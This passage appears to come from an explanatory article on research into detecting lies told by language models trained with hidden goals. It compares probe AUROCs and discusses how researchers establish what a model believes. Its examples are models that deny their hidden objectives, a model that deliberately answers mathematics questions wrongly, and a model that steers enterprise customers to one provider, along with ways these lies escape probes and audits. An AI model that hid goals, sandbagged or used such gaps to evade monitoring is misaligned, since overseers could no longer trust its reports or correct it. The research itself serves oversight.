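| Recommends one cloud provider to enterprise customers | 0.997 | 94% | 1.000 |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.935 | 50% | 0.977 |
| Praises the work of apparent Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.913 | 42% | 0.987 |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.913 | 37% | 0.988 |
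| Favours itself in comparisons of AI assistants | 0.904 | 17% | 0.959 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.830 | 25% | 0.876 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.806 | 48% | 0.927 |
| Answers mathematics questions in English wrongly | 0.626 | 5% | 0.927 |

Five of the eight AUROCs are between 0.904 and 0.997, but at a strict threshold the probe caught about half of the lies or fewer for every model except the one that recommends a cloud provider. A much simpler method, which compares the probabilities each model gave to "No" and "Yes" after the follow-up question, had a median AUROC of 0.913, and the axial probe had 0.908. On these tests, the output probabilities alone ranked the denials about as well as the probe did using the activations.

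### One model, two kinds of customer

Hollinsworth and colleagues built the model with the cloud-provider goal so that the same weights could produce both a lie and an honest denial. The last line of its system prompt identifies the user as either an enterprise or a free-tier customer. On questions about graphics processors, the model recommended the fictional provider Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 cases and to free-tier customers in none. When interrogated, it denied having the goal every time for both kinds of customer.

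The probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from other, honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.745 for free-tier customers. At the threshold that flagged 2% of honest enterprise answers, it flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free-tier ones. The team suggests that the model adopts a different persona for free-tier customers, and that this persona does not believe it has the goal. If so, the free-tier denials are honest, and a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 on them. The 0.245 above that could be a faint trace of the goal, or the probe may give higher scores to questions about the goal.

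Someone who audited this model only as a free-tier customer would find no lie, and a better probe would not help. The auditor would have to recreate the conditions in which the model pursues the goal. The researchers could do this easily because they had chosen those conditions.

### The mathematics sandbagger

All four FIBS probe designs did worst on the model that deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.64. Hollinsworth and colleagues then gave the same conversations to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It received activations from all 64 layers at every token. The oracle's AUROC was 0.80, still its lowest for any of the eight models, and at a 2% false-positive rate it detected only 18 of the 282 lies.

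One possible explanation is that the model does not believe it has this goal unless the conversation brings it up. To test this, the team inserted a math question and the model's own answer before the interrogation. The axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.927.

This does not show that the belief was missing before. With a deliberately wrong answer in the conversation, the denial is close to a contextual falsehood, which is the kind of falsehood the probe was trained on. A reader who checked the mathematics could also have become suspicious. The oracle's 0.80 is well above chance, so the original activations held at least some information that separated the lies from the honest denials.

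The way the team selected the lies is also evidence that the sandbagger did not completely lack the belief. They kept a denial only if the model's reasoning revealed the hidden goal, so the sandbagger had acknowledged its training just before denying it. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the model may represent the training as a fact about its past without treating it as a current goal. It tends to reason that it is "trained to underperform", while other models reason directly about what they do or know.

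Cooney and colleagues found strong evidence that the sandbagging generalises. On new problems, including a mathematics puzzle disguised as a hedge-fund interview question, their sandbagging models reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time. These tests always gave the model a mathematical problem, whereas the interrogation only asked about such problems. The evidence fits a belief that becomes active mainly when there is mathematics to do, but the wording of the reasoning could also explain the low scores.

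### Why the earlier study found weaker detection

To train each of their seven kinds of model, Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected the base model's responses under that prompt, had another model edit them for consistency, and fine-tuned the base model on the edited responses with the prompt removed. They then compared detection of these trained lies with detection of lies that ordinary models told when prompted. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

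| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe read after "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall to near-chance accuracy came from the thresholds. The two probes ranked the trained lies equally well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but their balanced accuracies were 0.52 and 0.65. The team had set both thresholds on ordinary chat, which can be a poor guide to how honest answers score in an interrogation. They also found that the released code of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrongly set its threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on deceptive role-play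 from 96% to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether training itself made lies harder to detect by putting the secret about the user's gender in the base model's system prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted model, compared with about 0.83 on models with the same secret trained into their weights. The instruction-pair probe reached only 0.68 even with the prompted secret, so its failure does not depend on the secret being in the weights.

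Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on the seven shared kinds of model, with a median AUROC of 0.94 for the axial probe compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The two probes differ in several ways:

- The "Did you lie?" probe learned from each model's own answers about which country a city is in, while the axial probe learned from the much more varied FIBS transcripts.
- The "Did you lie?" probe read one layer at one token, while the axial probe read six layers over the whole final question and reply.
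- The two teams asked different questions and used different honest answers for comparison.
- Cooney and colleagues averaged over two base models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one.

The single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS have medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The axial design accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 difference when compared with the best of these layers, and for all of it when compared with the worst. The other changes together account for at most about 0.11, and nobody has tested them separately.

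In this comparison, the axial probe could also draw on the model's reasoning, which mentioned the hidden goal. Its median over the same seven models was still 0.90 in the test without the reasoning, so the reasoning was not its main advantage. On the mathematics sandbagger, it scored 0.70, slightly below the "Did you lie?" probe's score of roughly 0.74, so using more layers, more tokens and far more training data gave it no advantage there.

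### How researchers establish belief

All these results depend on labels of what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues looked for the belief in the model's reasoning, then checked whether it affected tasks that did not mention it. For example, they asked the gender models to translate an English sentence about a trip to a bakery into French, where the verb ending depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. In such tests, the models built on the older base model acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases, and those built on the newer one did so in 78%.

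Many earlier experiments lacked such checks. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many were based on Llama-3.3-70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Without any hidden training, it answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret one. It also falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours in 17.5 to 20% of answers, while two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. If a model doesn't know what it has been trained to do, its denial may be false without being a lie, in which case a probe is right not to flag it.

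Verifying that a denial is a lie limits the test to lies that some method can detect, because researchers must first find the contrary belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured their best detector, a language model that read the reasoning and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, because they had selected the lies by the content of that reasoning. Smith and colleagues make a related objection to all labels based on reasoning. Such labels class unspoken deception as honest, so researchers who use them cannot tell whether a detector finds deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words.

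Another method is to ask the question neutrally, then apply pressure and look for a contradiction. Hollinsworth and colleagues selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then told it that the answer key marked a particular option, often a different one. If the model switched, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key and supplied the false reply "Yes." On all but the two weakest models, the axial probe caught 53 to 97% of these lies and flagged at most 7% of honest replies.

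Hopkins and colleagues used a similar set-up, with a star beside a wrong option, but doubt that the models always lied when they justified the starred answer without mentioning the star. The process that writes the explanation may have no access to what caused the choice, in which case the model is making up a plausible reason and conceals nothing. By contrast, the FIBS team checked the reasoning of three Nemotron-3 models and Kimi K3 and found the answer key mentioned in at least 98% of the deceptive cases.

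A contradiction can also come from a change of belief. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and ordinary questioning rarely got it to say otherwise. When they instead had Gemini play a fictional role, telling it to stop almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so a detector should not count its answer as a lie.

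Intent is harder still to establish. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player who bluffs with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The player is trying to change what an opponent believes, but the dog may just have learned that whining opens the door. One can test the dog by seeing whether it changes tactics when its owner is clearly sceptical, and test a model by varying its prompt in a similar way. But predicting behaviour from beliefs also requires some idea of what the agent wants. Food and safety are reasonable guesses for an animal, but a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. Several combinations of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour, and Smith and colleagues allow that there may be no fact about which is right. They consider agents more promising to study than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict its words.

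### No shared signal

Even with perfect labels, lies might have nothing in common inside a model. Smith and colleagues imagine a system that stores a prepared response to every possible question. People might call some of the responses deceptive, but nothing about how the system retrieves them would help a probe detect new ones. A monitor could still catch a false response by comparing it with the right answer, without using the system's internals.

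Smith and colleagues also give the more realistic example of a chess program that may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, yet the program may have no internal feature for them, since each can come from a general search for good moves. Deception could be a similar pattern in a model's behaviour, though the researchers do not think today's language models work in quite this way.

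*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* argues that when a model sincerely believes its harmful behaviour is good, there may be no conflict for a lie detector to read. Such a model is mistaken but not lying, so an operator needs a monitor that looks for the harm itself, for example by checking what an agent has done. The paper also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that activations can determine labels that no efficient reader can compute.
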